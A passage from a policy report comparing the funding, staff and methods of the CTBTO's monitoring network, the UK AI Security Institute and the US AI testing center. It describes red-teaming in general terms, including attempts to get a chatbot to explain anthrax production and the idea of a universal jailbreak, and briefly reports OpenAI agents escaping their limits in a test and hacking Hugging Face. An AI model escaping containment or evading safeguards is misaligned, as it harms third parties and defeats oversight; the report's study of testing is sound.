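| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
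| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 0 | 6 |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | 0 | 7 |
| **Total** | **321** | **293** | **8** | **20** |

Fourteen of the 16 laboratories are certified to analyse particles, but only five are certified to analyse gases such as xenon. The xenon equipment at the stations is also behind schedule, with 26 of the 40 planned systems certified. Work has not started on 13 of the missing stations. More money might not fix that, because the CTBTO cannot build in a country until its government agrees.

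Certified stations sometimes fail to send data. All 11 hydroacoustic stations were certified at the end of 2025, but half of one station had sent no data since 2014. In 2024, average data availability from certified stations ranged from 84% for the auxiliary seismic network to 98% for the infrasound network.

The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) puts total budgets from 1997 to 2025 at $1,773 million plus €1,175 million, or $3.04 billion at the December 2026 exchange rate. The document gives $3.15 billion because it uses a rate from July 2025, when the euro was worth more. Around 80% of the money went to verification, including $557.6 million to install and upgrade monitoring stations.

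That $557.6 million is the best available figure for the cost of building the network, but it includes upgrades to stations that already existed and leaves out what host states and donors paid directly. It also adds up spending from 29 years without adjusting for inflation, so the same network would cost more to build today.

Even so, installing and upgrading stations took less than a fifth of the total. The rest went on running the stations and the data centre, preparing for inspections, and paying for diplomacy and administration. A cost estimate for a similar system would therefore leave out most of the spending if it counted only hardware.

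States started small, giving the monitoring system $8.2 million for 1997, including $6 million to buy and install seismic stations, according to an early CTBTO planning document.

### Annual spending and staff

The 2025 budget was $81.5 million plus €57.8 million, which the CTBTO counts as $139.3 million, the same total as in 2026. Actual spending in 2025 was higher, at $158.0 million:

$122.51 million (General Fund) + $23.51 million (Capital Investment Fund) + $11.94 million (multi-year funds) = $157.96 million

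The General Fund pays for day-to-day work, and the CTBTO left about 4% of the fund's allocation for that year unspent. The Capital Investment Fund pays for installing and upgrading stations, and money can build up in it for years before the CTBTO spends it on a big project.

The CTBTO also committed $96.0 million to procurement in 2025, up from an already high level in 2024. Contracts signed in one year may lead to payments in the next, so this sum is not a share of the $158.0 million, but it shows how much of the work other organisations do. At the end of 2025, the CTBTO had contracts for testing or running 151 stations, 29 xenon systems and 14 laboratories.

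Two-thirds of the staff work on verification:

| Field of work | Staff, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| International Data Centre | 103 |
| Monitoring stations | 78 |
| On-site inspection | 33 |
| Quality management | 4 |
| **Verification, total** | **218** |
| Administration, law, diplomacy and management | 107 |
| **Total** | **325** |

Local institutions operate the network's roughly 300 stations in 89 countries, because 78 people could not run them alone. The CTBTO supplies parts, training and engineers. In 2025 it helped with maintenance or technical problems at over 130 stations, sometimes remotely, and sent 350 shipments to 63 host countries. Customs is a recurring problem. The CTBTO has negotiated agreements that exempt its equipment from taxes and duties, but they are in force in only 42 of the 89 host states.

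### The budget per facility

Dividing the annual budget by the 337 planned stations and laboratories gives:

$139.3 million ÷ 337 = about $413,000 per facility

Dividing the $139.3 million by the 337 facilities does not give the cost of running a station, because the money also covers the data centre, the inspection division, and the lawyers and accountants. Only about a quarter of the staff work in the monitoring division. The 337 facilities also include 30 that were not certified at the end of 2025, some of which do not exist yet.

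For the 120 auxiliary seismic stations, the CTBTO's budget covers little more than authenticating the data and sending them to Vienna. Host states are responsible for running and maintaining the stations, so most of that cost is not in its accounts.

The average also combines very different stations. A seismic station may be a few instruments in a vault. Station HA11, in the Pacific, has a cable that goes down to about 5,200 metres, according to the CTBTO's *Technical description of the IMS Hydroacoustic Network* (2026), and it cost $18 million to build. It was the most expensive station the CTBTO had ever built, according to an undated CTBTO page, and the US Air Force helped to pay for it. The $413,000 is better understood as the yearly cost of the whole verification system, spread over its sensors.

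### Ageing equipment and the repair of HA8

Many stations were built in the early 2000s and are now due for replacement parts at the same time. *The development of a long term strategy for the sustainment* (Pérez Campos and Grobbelaar, 2025), a September 2025 presentation, reported that 36% of stations were at the stage where major equipment needs replacing and warned that spare parts were running low. The CTBTO has to check that a station still meets the requirements after it gets new equipment, so the number of these checks roughly indicates how much equipment has been renewed. Pérez Campos counted 60 stations that had been checked this way, compared with 273 that had been certified.

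The CTBTO worked on 62 replacement projects in 2025 and finished 13 of them. It also made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had stopped working properly or might soon do so. Delaying the replacement of durable equipment is sensible up to a point, but the savings disappear if the equipment fails first and the station cannot operate until new parts arrive.

Hydroacoustic stations are the most expensive part of the network. *Lifecycle of IMS hydroacoustic hydrophone stations, and technical approach to their sustainment*, by Zampolli, Çorakçı and Metz, gives lifespans of about five years for the electronics on shore, at least 25 to 30 for the hydrophones, and well over 40 for the undersea cable. It recommends replacing the cheap electronics on a schedule but repairing the cable and hydrophones only when they fail. Age is a small risk to a cable, and anchors, fishing gear and underwater landslides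 are much bigger ones, so the most expensive repairs tend to be unpredictable.

The HA8 station, at Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, has two sets of hydrophones, north and south of the island. In March 2014 the northern cable broke 189 km from shore, at a depth of more than 1.5 km, and the hydrophones at the far end lost power and sent no data for 12 years.

The U.S. Navy surveyed the seabed to find out whether to repair or replace the cable. According to the CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*, a cable ship then loaded in Singapore, sailed to the site and used a grapnel to cut the cable and pull up one end. Nobody knew whether the hydrophones still worked, so technicians connected them to test equipment on board and got a good signal. They then spliced in a new length of cable, joining the glass fibres and sealing the joints against the pressure. Data reached Vienna on 17 June 2026, and for the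 first time all 11 hydroacoustic stations were fully working.

After a tsunami destroyed station HA3 off Chile in 2010, rebuilding it took four years and over $20 million, according to the CTBTO's *Welcome back HA03*. That is about a seventh of the CTBTO's annual budget for one of its 321 stations. HA8 needed less work because its hydrophones had survived, but the northern set was still out of action for almost half the time since 2000.

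### A frozen budget and unpaid dues

The CTBTO has to pay for this replacement work under the same policy of zero nominal growth as the IAEA. If prices rise by 3% a year, its frozen budget will buy about $4 million less in 2026 than in 2025 and about $8 million less in 2027, a loss of roughly $12 million over the two years.

States let the CTBTO keep $12.4 million of its 2022–2023 cash surplus, including $9.9 million for maintaining stations and $2.3 million for training and similar help to member states. On these assumptions, the money roughly offsets two years of inflation. It leaves nothing extra for the backlog of old equipment, and states can give up this surplus only once.

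In May 2026 the EU (2026) expressed concern about the frozen budget's effect on the network and about growing "technical debt", meaning replacement work that the CTBTO has put off. Perez Campos and Grobbelaar set out a 20-year replacement plan and conclude that there is a "critical funding gap". If the gap persists, they expect more stations to be out of action for long periods, events to be located less precisely, and the risk of missing an important event to rise.

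Both work for the CTBTO, and Pérez Campos runs the division that would receive much of the money, so they have some incentive to give a large estimate. The 2024 data also do not show the network collapsing. But the urgent purchases and the long list of replacement projects fit their account, and a network whose stations are of similar age could deteriorate quickly.

If the money does not come, they expect the CTBTO to rely more on donations and on states' own monitoring systems. This would weaken one of the network's best features, which is that a small country gets the same data as the United States and doesn't have to trust anyone else's account of what happened.

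Late payments add to the budget pressure. By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had received only about 84% of that year's dues. If states owed the whole of the 2025 budget, the unpaid part was about $12.8 million plus €9.5 million, or $23 million at the December 2026 exchange rate. This is nearly as much as the CTBTO spent from its Capital Investment Fund in 2025. By May 2026, collection had improved slightly, and the EU was asking the secretariat to share its contingency plans in case the money was never paid.

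### What host states and donors pay

The auxiliary stations, which host states are supposed to maintain at their own expense, are a large hidden contribution to the network. They made up 90 of the 134 stations that detected North Korea's biggest test, in 2017, according to the CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017).

Rich countries with their own seismic networks can do this easily enough. Poorer ones often struggle, and a station may stop sending data until a donor helps. Two Indonesian stations resumed operations in 2025 with help from Italy and the European Union. In Kazakhstan, flooded underground vaults caused problems at the Borovoye auxiliary station. *AS057-Borovoye Seismic Station Upgrade*, a report by the country's National Nuclear Center, says that Kazakhstan, Germany and the CTBTO paid for new above-ground housing and modern instruments between 2023 and 2025.

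The EU's voluntary contributions have come to more than €36 million since 2006, or somewhat under €2 million a year. Much of the other help is in kind and has no stated value. The CTBTO's *Voluntary Contributions* (2025) lists monitoring software from Norway and France, a French xenon detector on loan, and experts from Australia, France, South Korea and Russia. The data centre is basing its new analysis system on software donated by the United States. Support for HA8 came mainly from the United States and the United Kingdom, but also from Denmark, Finland, Israel and Slovakia.

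The $139.3 million budget therefore understates what the world spends on the network. Nobody seems to have added up the rest, which includes salaries at host institutions in dozens of countries.

### Paying for a treaty that is not in force

States have put about $3 billion into verifying a treaty that is not yet in force. By July 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the CTBTO (2026), but nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it takes effect had not done so. The United States is one of the nine but helped pay to repair HA8. China is another, and the CTBTO certified a new infrasound station there in 2025.

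One reason to keep funding the network is that its data are already useful. Twenty-two states have agreements to use them for tsunami warnings, and scientists use them to study subjects as varied as whales and the climate. The other reason is that the network supports the norm against testing. The CTBTO counts 10 occasions of testing since the treaty opened for signature, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before. The network isn't the only cause of that decline, since the United States, Russia and Britain had already stopped testing by then. But it means that a government considering a secret test has to assume others will find out.

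On-site inspection is the part of the system that states have paid for but cannot use. Besides the 33 staff in Vienna, the CTBTO has a roster of about 240 trained stand-in inspectors, who must pass refresher tests to stay on it. It held large field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. Sri Lanka was to host the third in 2025 but withdrew that February, so the CTBTO moved the exercise to Namibia and postponed it to 2026.

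## The UK AI Security Institute: budget, staff and computing power

The UK institute had a budget of £66 million (about $85 million) for the financial year 2025/26 and employs more than 100 technical staff. It can use public supercomputers worth many times its budget. But it has no legal right to see a model before release, so its most important tests depend on the developers' consent.

### From £100 million to £60 million a year

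In 2023 the British government committed an initial £100 million to a taskforce on advanced AI that later became the institute. This was start-up money, so it is a poor guide to the institute's normal annual running costs.

In June 2025 the government set aside £240 million for the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. This was a small cut because the money has to last four years, even though the total is larger than the original £100 million. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) published the annual figures that October, for financial years starting in April.

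| Financial year | Planned budget | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66 million | $85 million |
| 2026/27 | £60 million | $78 million |
| 2027/28 | £60 million | $78 million |
| 2028/29 | £60 million | $78 million |
| 2029/30 | £60 million | $78 million |
| **Total, 2026/27 to 2029/30** | **£240 million** | **$311 million** |

According to a footnote, the money is for "planned activity to maintain current operations", although £60 million is 9% less than the institute had the year before. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26, leaving the institute with 16% less buying power than it had in 2025/26.

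According to the introduction and the other footnotes, the table covers research and development budgets, rounded to the nearest million, and DSIT calls the figures a guide that may differ from its actual spending. DSIT can move money between years and take it away from programmes that underspend or underperform. The table gives the institute's budget as a single figure, without separating pay, computing and grants. That figure, £240 million, is about 0.4% of DSIT's planned research spending over the four years. The National Measurement System, which maintains the country's measurement standards, gets more than twice as much as the institute.

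Ministers have since reorganised the departments. By September 2026, the AI minister belonged to both the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, as a parliamentary committee's letter shows (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). The institute's 2026/27 spending may therefore appear in a different department's accounts.

The flat plan lasted about a year. On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced "an additional £120 million investment" in the institute, for testing new AI systems and developing technical standards. The money was part of the Budget four days later. The Treasury presented it as a lump sum, so the effect on the annual budget depends on how long it has to last:

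| If the £120 million covers | Extra per year | Annual budget, including the planned £60 million |
|---|---|---|
| Four years, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £30 million | £90 million |
| Three years from April 2027 | £40 million | £100 million |
| Two years from April 2027 | £60 million | £120 million |

In each case the four-year total rises from £240 million to £360 million. The planned £60 million is still the safest figure for 2026/27, though it may be too low.

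According to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026), the same Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. It also included £165 million for work on biological threats. These are separate projects, even if the institute's staff help with them, and adding them to its budget would more than double the apparent increase.

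### Staff and pay

The institute had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. It now reports more than 100 technical staff. Its total headcount is higher because it also has policy, operations and strategy teams, which include people from the prime minister's office and the security services.

The 2025/26 budget is at most £660,000 per technical employee, but their pay accounts for only part of that. If, for illustration, a technical specialist costs £150,000 a year including pension and overheads, 100 of them would cost £15 million, or less than a quarter of the budget. The rest has to cover other staff, outside experts, software, computing and grants.

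*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute pays less than the private sector but has still brought top technical people into government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

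Staff hired from the companies know how a developer builds a model and where its safeguards are likely to be weak. However, some of them are testing the work of former colleagues, and the companies can offer them better-paid jobs at any time. IAEA inspectors face less of this temptation, because no private industry offers several times their salary for skills such as verifying the contents of a spent fuel pond.

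### Computing power and grants

The institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, nearly 23 times its 2025/26 budget. The machines include Isambard-AI, which DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) described as one of Europe's most powerful supercomputers built for AI. Isambard-AI is part of the AI Research Resource, a national pool of computers for researchers that the government promised in 2025 to expand twentyfold.

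The £1.5 billion is the value of machines that the institute shares with other users, so only a fraction of it counts as institute spending. Suppose the machines last five years and the institute uses 2% of their time. Its share would be worth:

(£1,500 million ÷ 5) × 2% = £6 million a year

That would be a tenth of the Institute's planned budget for 2026/27, not counting electricity and technicians, and it would not appear in that budget. The 2% is invented, but it illustrates how much a comparison could leave out.

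How much computing the institute needs depends on the kind of model it is testing. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, and the institute's staff send it tasks remotely. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but to test one properly, the institute has to run it on its own or borrowed machines. Research that involves retraining or modifying a model also takes a lot of computing.

The institute has also awarded more than £15 million in research grants. The grants let it draw on university researchers who would not join the civil service, but it cannot spend that money on its own testing.

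### How the institute tests a model

The institute needs the developer's agreement to test a model before deployment. Staff need to know which version they will get, how long they can have it and whether its safeguards are switched on. They can use a version without safeguards to find out what the model can do, and the finished version to find out how much of that a member of the public could get it to do.

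The institute may need the US government's cooperation, as well as the developer's, to evaluate American models. In October 2026 it was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

Next, staff choose a harm and work out the steps a person or model would have to complete to cause it. In the institute's first published exercise, in April 2024, they tested publicly available models on cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of safeguards, and the ability to act autonomously. Each task needs a clear rule for success and a baseline, such as how well an expert does without help. Once every new model solves all the tasks, the scores no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one, and somebody has to write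 harder tasks.

Software handles much of the repetitive work. In 2024 the institute released Inspect, a free platform that gives a model tasks, records what it does and scores the results. Models vary from one attempt to the next, so a single run is not enough. If a model breaks into a test network in one attempt out of 20, a single run has a 95% chance of missing this. Over 50 runs, the chance of seeing at least one success is:

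1 − 0.95^50 = 92%

Repeated runs use a lot of computing, especially if each one takes hours.

Experts also attack the model by hand, which is called red-teaming. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four specialists trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. They asked in various ways, and when the chatbot refused, they used a custom algorithm. The most valuable result of such work is a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past a model's safeguards for almost any forbidden request.

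Institute staff then give their findings to the developer. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes strengthening safeguards as joint work with the companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-deployment tests. The developer still decides whether to fix a weakness and whether to delay the release until it is fixed.

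The institute's last step is publication. It cannot sensibly publish a working jailbreak or a recipe for a weapon, so outsiders mostly see its methods and general results. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combined results from several generations of models. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Leung called the trends report the most robust public evidence so far from a government body on how quickly advanced AI is improving. She helps to run the institute, so she isn't neutral, though few other governments had published anything to compare the report with.

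### What the tests found

In the red-teaming covered by the *Trends Report*, the institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time its staff needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations, as Computer Weekly reported. This is real progress, and the delay might well stop an impulsive individual, but several hours of skilled work is a small obstacle for a hostile government or a well-organised criminal group.

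In 2026 the institute also measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. Staff tested both kinds, matched each recent open model with older closed models that performed about as well, and measured the gap between their release dates. The institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

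The midpoint of the range fell from eight months to five and a half. If a closed model turns out to be good at hacking, its company can add safeguards or restrict who uses it, but nobody can do that for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If the institute's estimate is right, a hacking ability reaches open-weight models about half a year after it first appears in a closed one, which gives governments, companies and hospitals little time to fix their computers.

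This evaluation is useful partly because it did not depend on special access from developers. Anyone can download the open models, and the closed models they matched were months old. The institute needed staff who could write and score hacking tasks, and enough computing power to run the tasks on many models. A university with the same staff and computing power could have done the evaluation. The institute's special access matters for models that have not yet been released.

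RealityTest, which the AI Security Institute published in June 2026, checks whether an AI system admits to being an AI when someone asks. The institute based the questions on the ways real users probe a system's identity, and covered five languages in both text and speech. Asking each model one typed English question would have cost less, but a system that answers honestly in written English might not do so on the phone in another language. Companies increasingly use voice systems to talk to customers.

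Ten days later the institute released more of its testing software for other groups to reuse. Anything those groups save by not writing their own is a benefit of the institute's budget, but it doesn't appear in any accounts.

### What the institute cannot do

The institute is not a regulator and cannot inspect a data centre, block a release or force a company to hand over a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the company and the government disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee, a cross-party group of MPs, found ten gaps in British AI rules, including the lack of powers to get access to models and to stop their use.

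The institute's lack of a right to inspect company premises matters because some of the risk arises before release. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their limits during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. The institute's pre-deployment tests in London examine the models that companies choose to submit. They would probably not reveal how well a company contains agents on its own computers, which is closer to what an IAEA inspector would check on site. In her September letter about the incident, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

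The government has changed its position on AI regulation several times. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked about giving the institute binding powers, and the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). A year later, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". According to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), ministers proposed that same month to add a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Under it, they could inspect AI companies in any country and test their systems, with wide freedom to decide when to do so.

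The clause is not yet law, and other ministers sound less keen. In early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing of advanced models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his argument that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it regulated alone.

The two positions may be compatible. The clause would let ministers inspect a company if they saw a reason to, whereas a testing law would make every developer submit each advanced model. Reynolds also has a point about leverage. Most leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British courts, and Britain's strongest sanction is to keep their products out of its market. That would hurt British customers immediately but might barely affect the company.

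But if Britain is too small a market to require companies to submit to testing, it is also too small to stop them from ending voluntary testing, so the present arrangement looks fragile. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that the institute's early access to models has already been under threat.

### The best equipped, and whether that is enough

Few people dispute that the UK institute leads its field. Its budget is larger than the US center's. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, often set up with British help. *The Economist* called Britain "the closest the world has to an AI safety inspector" in a headline cited by the encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*. The institute has the staff and computers to run its own experiments, so it does not have to rely on the results that AI companies report.

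The cost of testing is probably rising faster than inflation. Developers release new models every few months, and as models become able to work on their own for longer, each test run takes longer and uses more computing power. Better safeguards also make testing more expensive, since experts who once broke safeguards in minutes now need hours. Yet under the 2025 plan, the institute's budget would have fallen each year in real terms.

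The institute can reduce some of these costs by automating more of the work and reusing tasks that other institutes have written, and it pays nothing for the expansion of public computing. The extra £120 million also addresses much of the criticism, at least for now. If it covers three years from April 2027, the annual budget will be about £100 million, well above the roughly £69 million needed to match 2% annual inflation from 2025/26 to 2027/28. The margin will shrink if prices for skilled staff and computing rise much faster than 2% a year.

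Companies are also contributing to British government work on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading developer, have promised the new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is more than three years of the institute's budget as planned before the October increase. The lab is separate from the institute, and the credits presumably cost the companies less than their list price, but a government that accepts this much help may find it harder to confront the same companies over an unsafe model.

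More money would let the institute test more models, more thoroughly and in more languages, but it would not give staff the right to see a model that a developer wanted to keep private. Britain would need either a law that developers could not ignore without serious consequences or an agreement with the governments of the countries where they are based to secure that right.

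## The US center for testing AI models: budget, staff and cost estimates

The US center had between $10 million and $15 million for fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), depending on whether a loan is included. Even with the loan, that is less than a fifth of the UK institute's budget. The White House has asked for $27 million for 2027, and the more ambitious plans for the center would cost $84 million to $100 million a year.

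### Three names and a longer list of tasks

The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement standards agency. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more emphasis on national security and foreign AI. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for all AI, so the new name doesn't mean the center studies only AI that is smarter than people.

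The center's tasks have changed along with its name. Under President Biden, companies voluntarily shared details of their models with the center and followed its testing guidelines. In March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, helping to deploy American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. The first two are closer to trade promotion than to safety testing, so some of the center's small budget pays for work that an inspectorate doesn't do.

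### The money for 2026

Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI in 2026, including up to $10 million for the center, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the center also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, so in effect it has had zero nominal growth, like the two bodies in Vienna.

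It also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to government computer systems. The loan covers fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants a bigger center, counts half of it in each year, which gives about $15 million for 2026:

$10 million (appropriation) + $5 million (half the loan) = $15 million

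It is reasonable to count the loan because it was for building evaluation tools, testing models and related research, which is close to the center's main job. But the loan ends with fiscal 2026. If Congress provides the same $10 million in 2027, the center will have a third less to spend than the year before.

Hiring, as well as the approved budget, appears to limit what the center can do. NIST had $51.0 million for all its AI work in 2025 and committed $38.2 million, leaving a quarter for later. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows the equivalent of 67 full-time staff that year against 81 authorised positions. The figures do not separate the center from the rest of NIST's AI work, but they suggest that hiring was slow. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that it is hard to recruit people who could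 easily earn more in the private sector.

### The 2027 request

Official documents give two figures for the center's 2027 budget request. In June 2026, NIST's budget director and a colleague told an advisory committee that the center's funding would rise from $11 million to $28 million (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026). The budget submission to Congress lists a base of $11 million and an increase of $16.053 million, for a total of about $27 million.

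The extra million seems to be inflation. NIST wants $73.0 million for all its AI work in 2027, against $56.0 million in 2026, which is a rise of $17.0 million. But $0.947 million of this only covers higher prices across the whole AI programme:

$73.0 million − ($56.0 million + $0.947 million) = $16.053 million

The slides appear to allocate the whole $17.0 million to the center. $27 million is the better figure because it comes from the submission, which is the formal request and shows how the total was calculated.

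Of the increase, $11 million is for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million is for research and published evaluations. The submission also breaks it down by what the money would buy:

| Use of the increase in 2027 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pay and benefits for new staff | $5.08 million |
| Research and development contracts | $2.96 million |
| Other outside services | $2.71 million |
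| Communications, utilities and similar charges | $1.92 million |
| Equipment | $1.83 million |
| Grants | $0.83 million |
| Supplies, maintenance, travel and printing | $0.72 million |
| **Total** | **$16.05 million** |

Less than a third of it is pay. Computing has no line of its own and is probably spread over equipment, services and communications.

In return for the increase, NIST promises to publish eight evaluations of advanced models in 2027 instead of four, rising to 12 a year from 2029. Over five years, that is 54 reports instead of 23. The increase would cost about $80 million over the same period, or $2.6 million for each extra report. This overstates the cost of a report because the money also pays for tests that will not be made public.

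### The number of staff

The budget submission has no separate headcount for the center. All of NIST's AI work had 93 positions in 2026, so the center must have fewer than that. If its share of the positions matches its share of the money, it has about 18:

93 × ($11 million ÷ $56.9 million) = 18

That is a rough guess, because the loan may pay for more people and the count would not include specialists borrowed from other agencies. At the Institute for Progress's rate of $350,000 per person, $15 million would pay for at most about 43 people, with nothing left for computing. The true number is probably between 15 and 40, compared with more than 100 technical staff at the UK institute.

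The 2027 request would add 34 positions, including AI evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking. NIST expects to fill them gradually, so they count as 25 full-time staff in the first year. The planned salaries for the technical posts are $143,913 and $169,279, which is good pay for a civil servant but far less than AI companies offer the people they compete to hire.

### What Congress has done with the request

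Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026 without a settled budget for the center. The House Appropriations Committee had approved its version of the spending bill on 13 May in a party-line vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Commerce-Justice-Science Bill Gets Committee Nod* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's version, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), is dated 12 November and was still a draft that committee members could amend. Both chambers must agree on one text before any of the increase takes effect. Congress usually covers such gaps with temporary funding at about the previous year's rate, which for the center means about $10 million.

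The center's $27 million would also leave less money for other science at NIST. The White House wants a real increase only for the agency's AI work. It would cut quantum research by $29.5 million, biotechnology by $20.4 million and basic measurement science by $52.9 million. The House bill gives NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, close to the $729.2 million requested and well below the $843.9 million they had in 2026. The House can fit the center's increase within that total only if it also accepts most of the cuts.

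A separate bill would put the center into law. It would authorise funding, but Congress would still have to provide the money through a spending bill. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee unanimously approved $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032 on 25 June. This is less than the White House had already requested. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He withdrew another amendment, which would have removed a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire, for much the same reason.

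A larger budget for the center seems to have support. The committee's chairman and its senior Democrat both favour more money, and Kratsios says the center could "certainly benefit from more resources". In April Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations, including universities and software companies, asked House appropriators to increase the funding. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to increase it, though a company that the center tests may prefer voluntary testing by a well-funded center to regulation.

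The government has a few ways to find money for the center without waiting for Congress. The Institute for Progress suggests moving it from elsewhere in NIST, where it considers about 70% of the main research account flexible, or from a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses. But the 2026 spending law requires agencies to get the appropriations committees' approval before moving money away from the programmes it lists, and a one-off fund is a poor way to pay permanent salaries.

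### What the center would need to do everything

The Institute for Progress has published the most detailed estimate of what the center should cost. It took the center's tasks from Lutnick's 2025 announcement and the AI Action Plan, the White House's July 2025 strategy, then estimated how many people each task would need. It consulted people at organisations that test AI and compared its staffing estimates with staff numbers at similar bodies, including the UK institute.

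The estimate covers two versions of the center. A limited center, at $26 million a year, could run basic tests for the worst risks, write baseline standards and do some research on foreign AI. An equipped center, at $84 million a year, could do all the tasks. It would test models more often and more thoroughly, work closely with the intelligence agencies, and help set up a system for banks, utilities and others to warn one another about AI-enabled attacks. The White House's $27 million would pay for roughly the limited center.

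The calculation starts with a salary of $195,200, near the top of the normal federal pay scale. Benefits and the other costs of employing someone at NIST bring this to about $350,000:

$195,200 × 1.8 = $351,360

Dividing the four workstreams by this figure gives almost exact whole numbers of people, so the workstream costs evidently consist of staff costs alone:

| Workstream for the equipped center | Cost | Implied staff |
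|---|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor AI progress and run evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| **Total** | **$52.0 million** | **148** |

For the other $32 million, the think tank adds the cost of leadership and support staff, then 10% for overheads. It then adds 10% of the resulting sum for contracts and grants, and 8% for computing.

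Its published ratio for support staff is one for every six to ten technical staff, or 15 to 25 people. With that many, the total comes to between $74 million and $79 million. Getting to $84 million takes about 36 leaders and support staff, or one for every four specialists. The think tank may have counted the leaders separately from the ratio. On that assumption, the full sum looks like this:

| Item | Cost |
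|---|---|
| 148 specialists | $52.0 million |
| About 36 leaders and support staff | $12.6 million |
| Overheads (10% of the above) | $6.5 million |
| Contracts and grants (10% of the sum so far) | $7.1 million |
| Computing (8% of the same sum) | $5.7 million |
| **Total** | **$83.9 million** |

Everything in this table is a multiple of headcount and salary, so those two numbers drive the result. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

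| Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| As in the estimate | $84 million |
| No separate 10% for overheads | $76 million |
| 35 people developing evaluations and standards instead of 70 | $68 million |
| The average salary in NIST's 2027 request, $146,000 | $63 million |
| $500,000 per employee, all costs included | $119 million |
| Four times as much computing | $101 million |

Some of these changes are easy to defend. The 1.8 multiplier already covers much of the cost of running an office, so the extra 10% for overheads may count some of that cost twice. The think tank also acknowledges that its estimate uses the same salary for everyone, which is too high for administrators and too low for the most senior researchers.

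Computing is the weakest part of the estimate. Its cost depends on how many models the center tests, how long each test runs and whether the developer supplies the machines, so it doesn't rise in proportion to the number of employees. The UK institute's accounts don't help much in choosing a percentage, because they leave out the public supercomputers it uses. If tests require models to work on their own for days at a time, $5.7 million a year could run out quickly.

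The center may permanently need the 70 people in its largest workstream, who develop evaluations and standards. The Institute for Progress expects the center to build most of its evaluations early, run them for many years, then move the staff to other work. A test for political censorship in Chinese models may last that long, but tests for hacking or biology need replacing as models improve.

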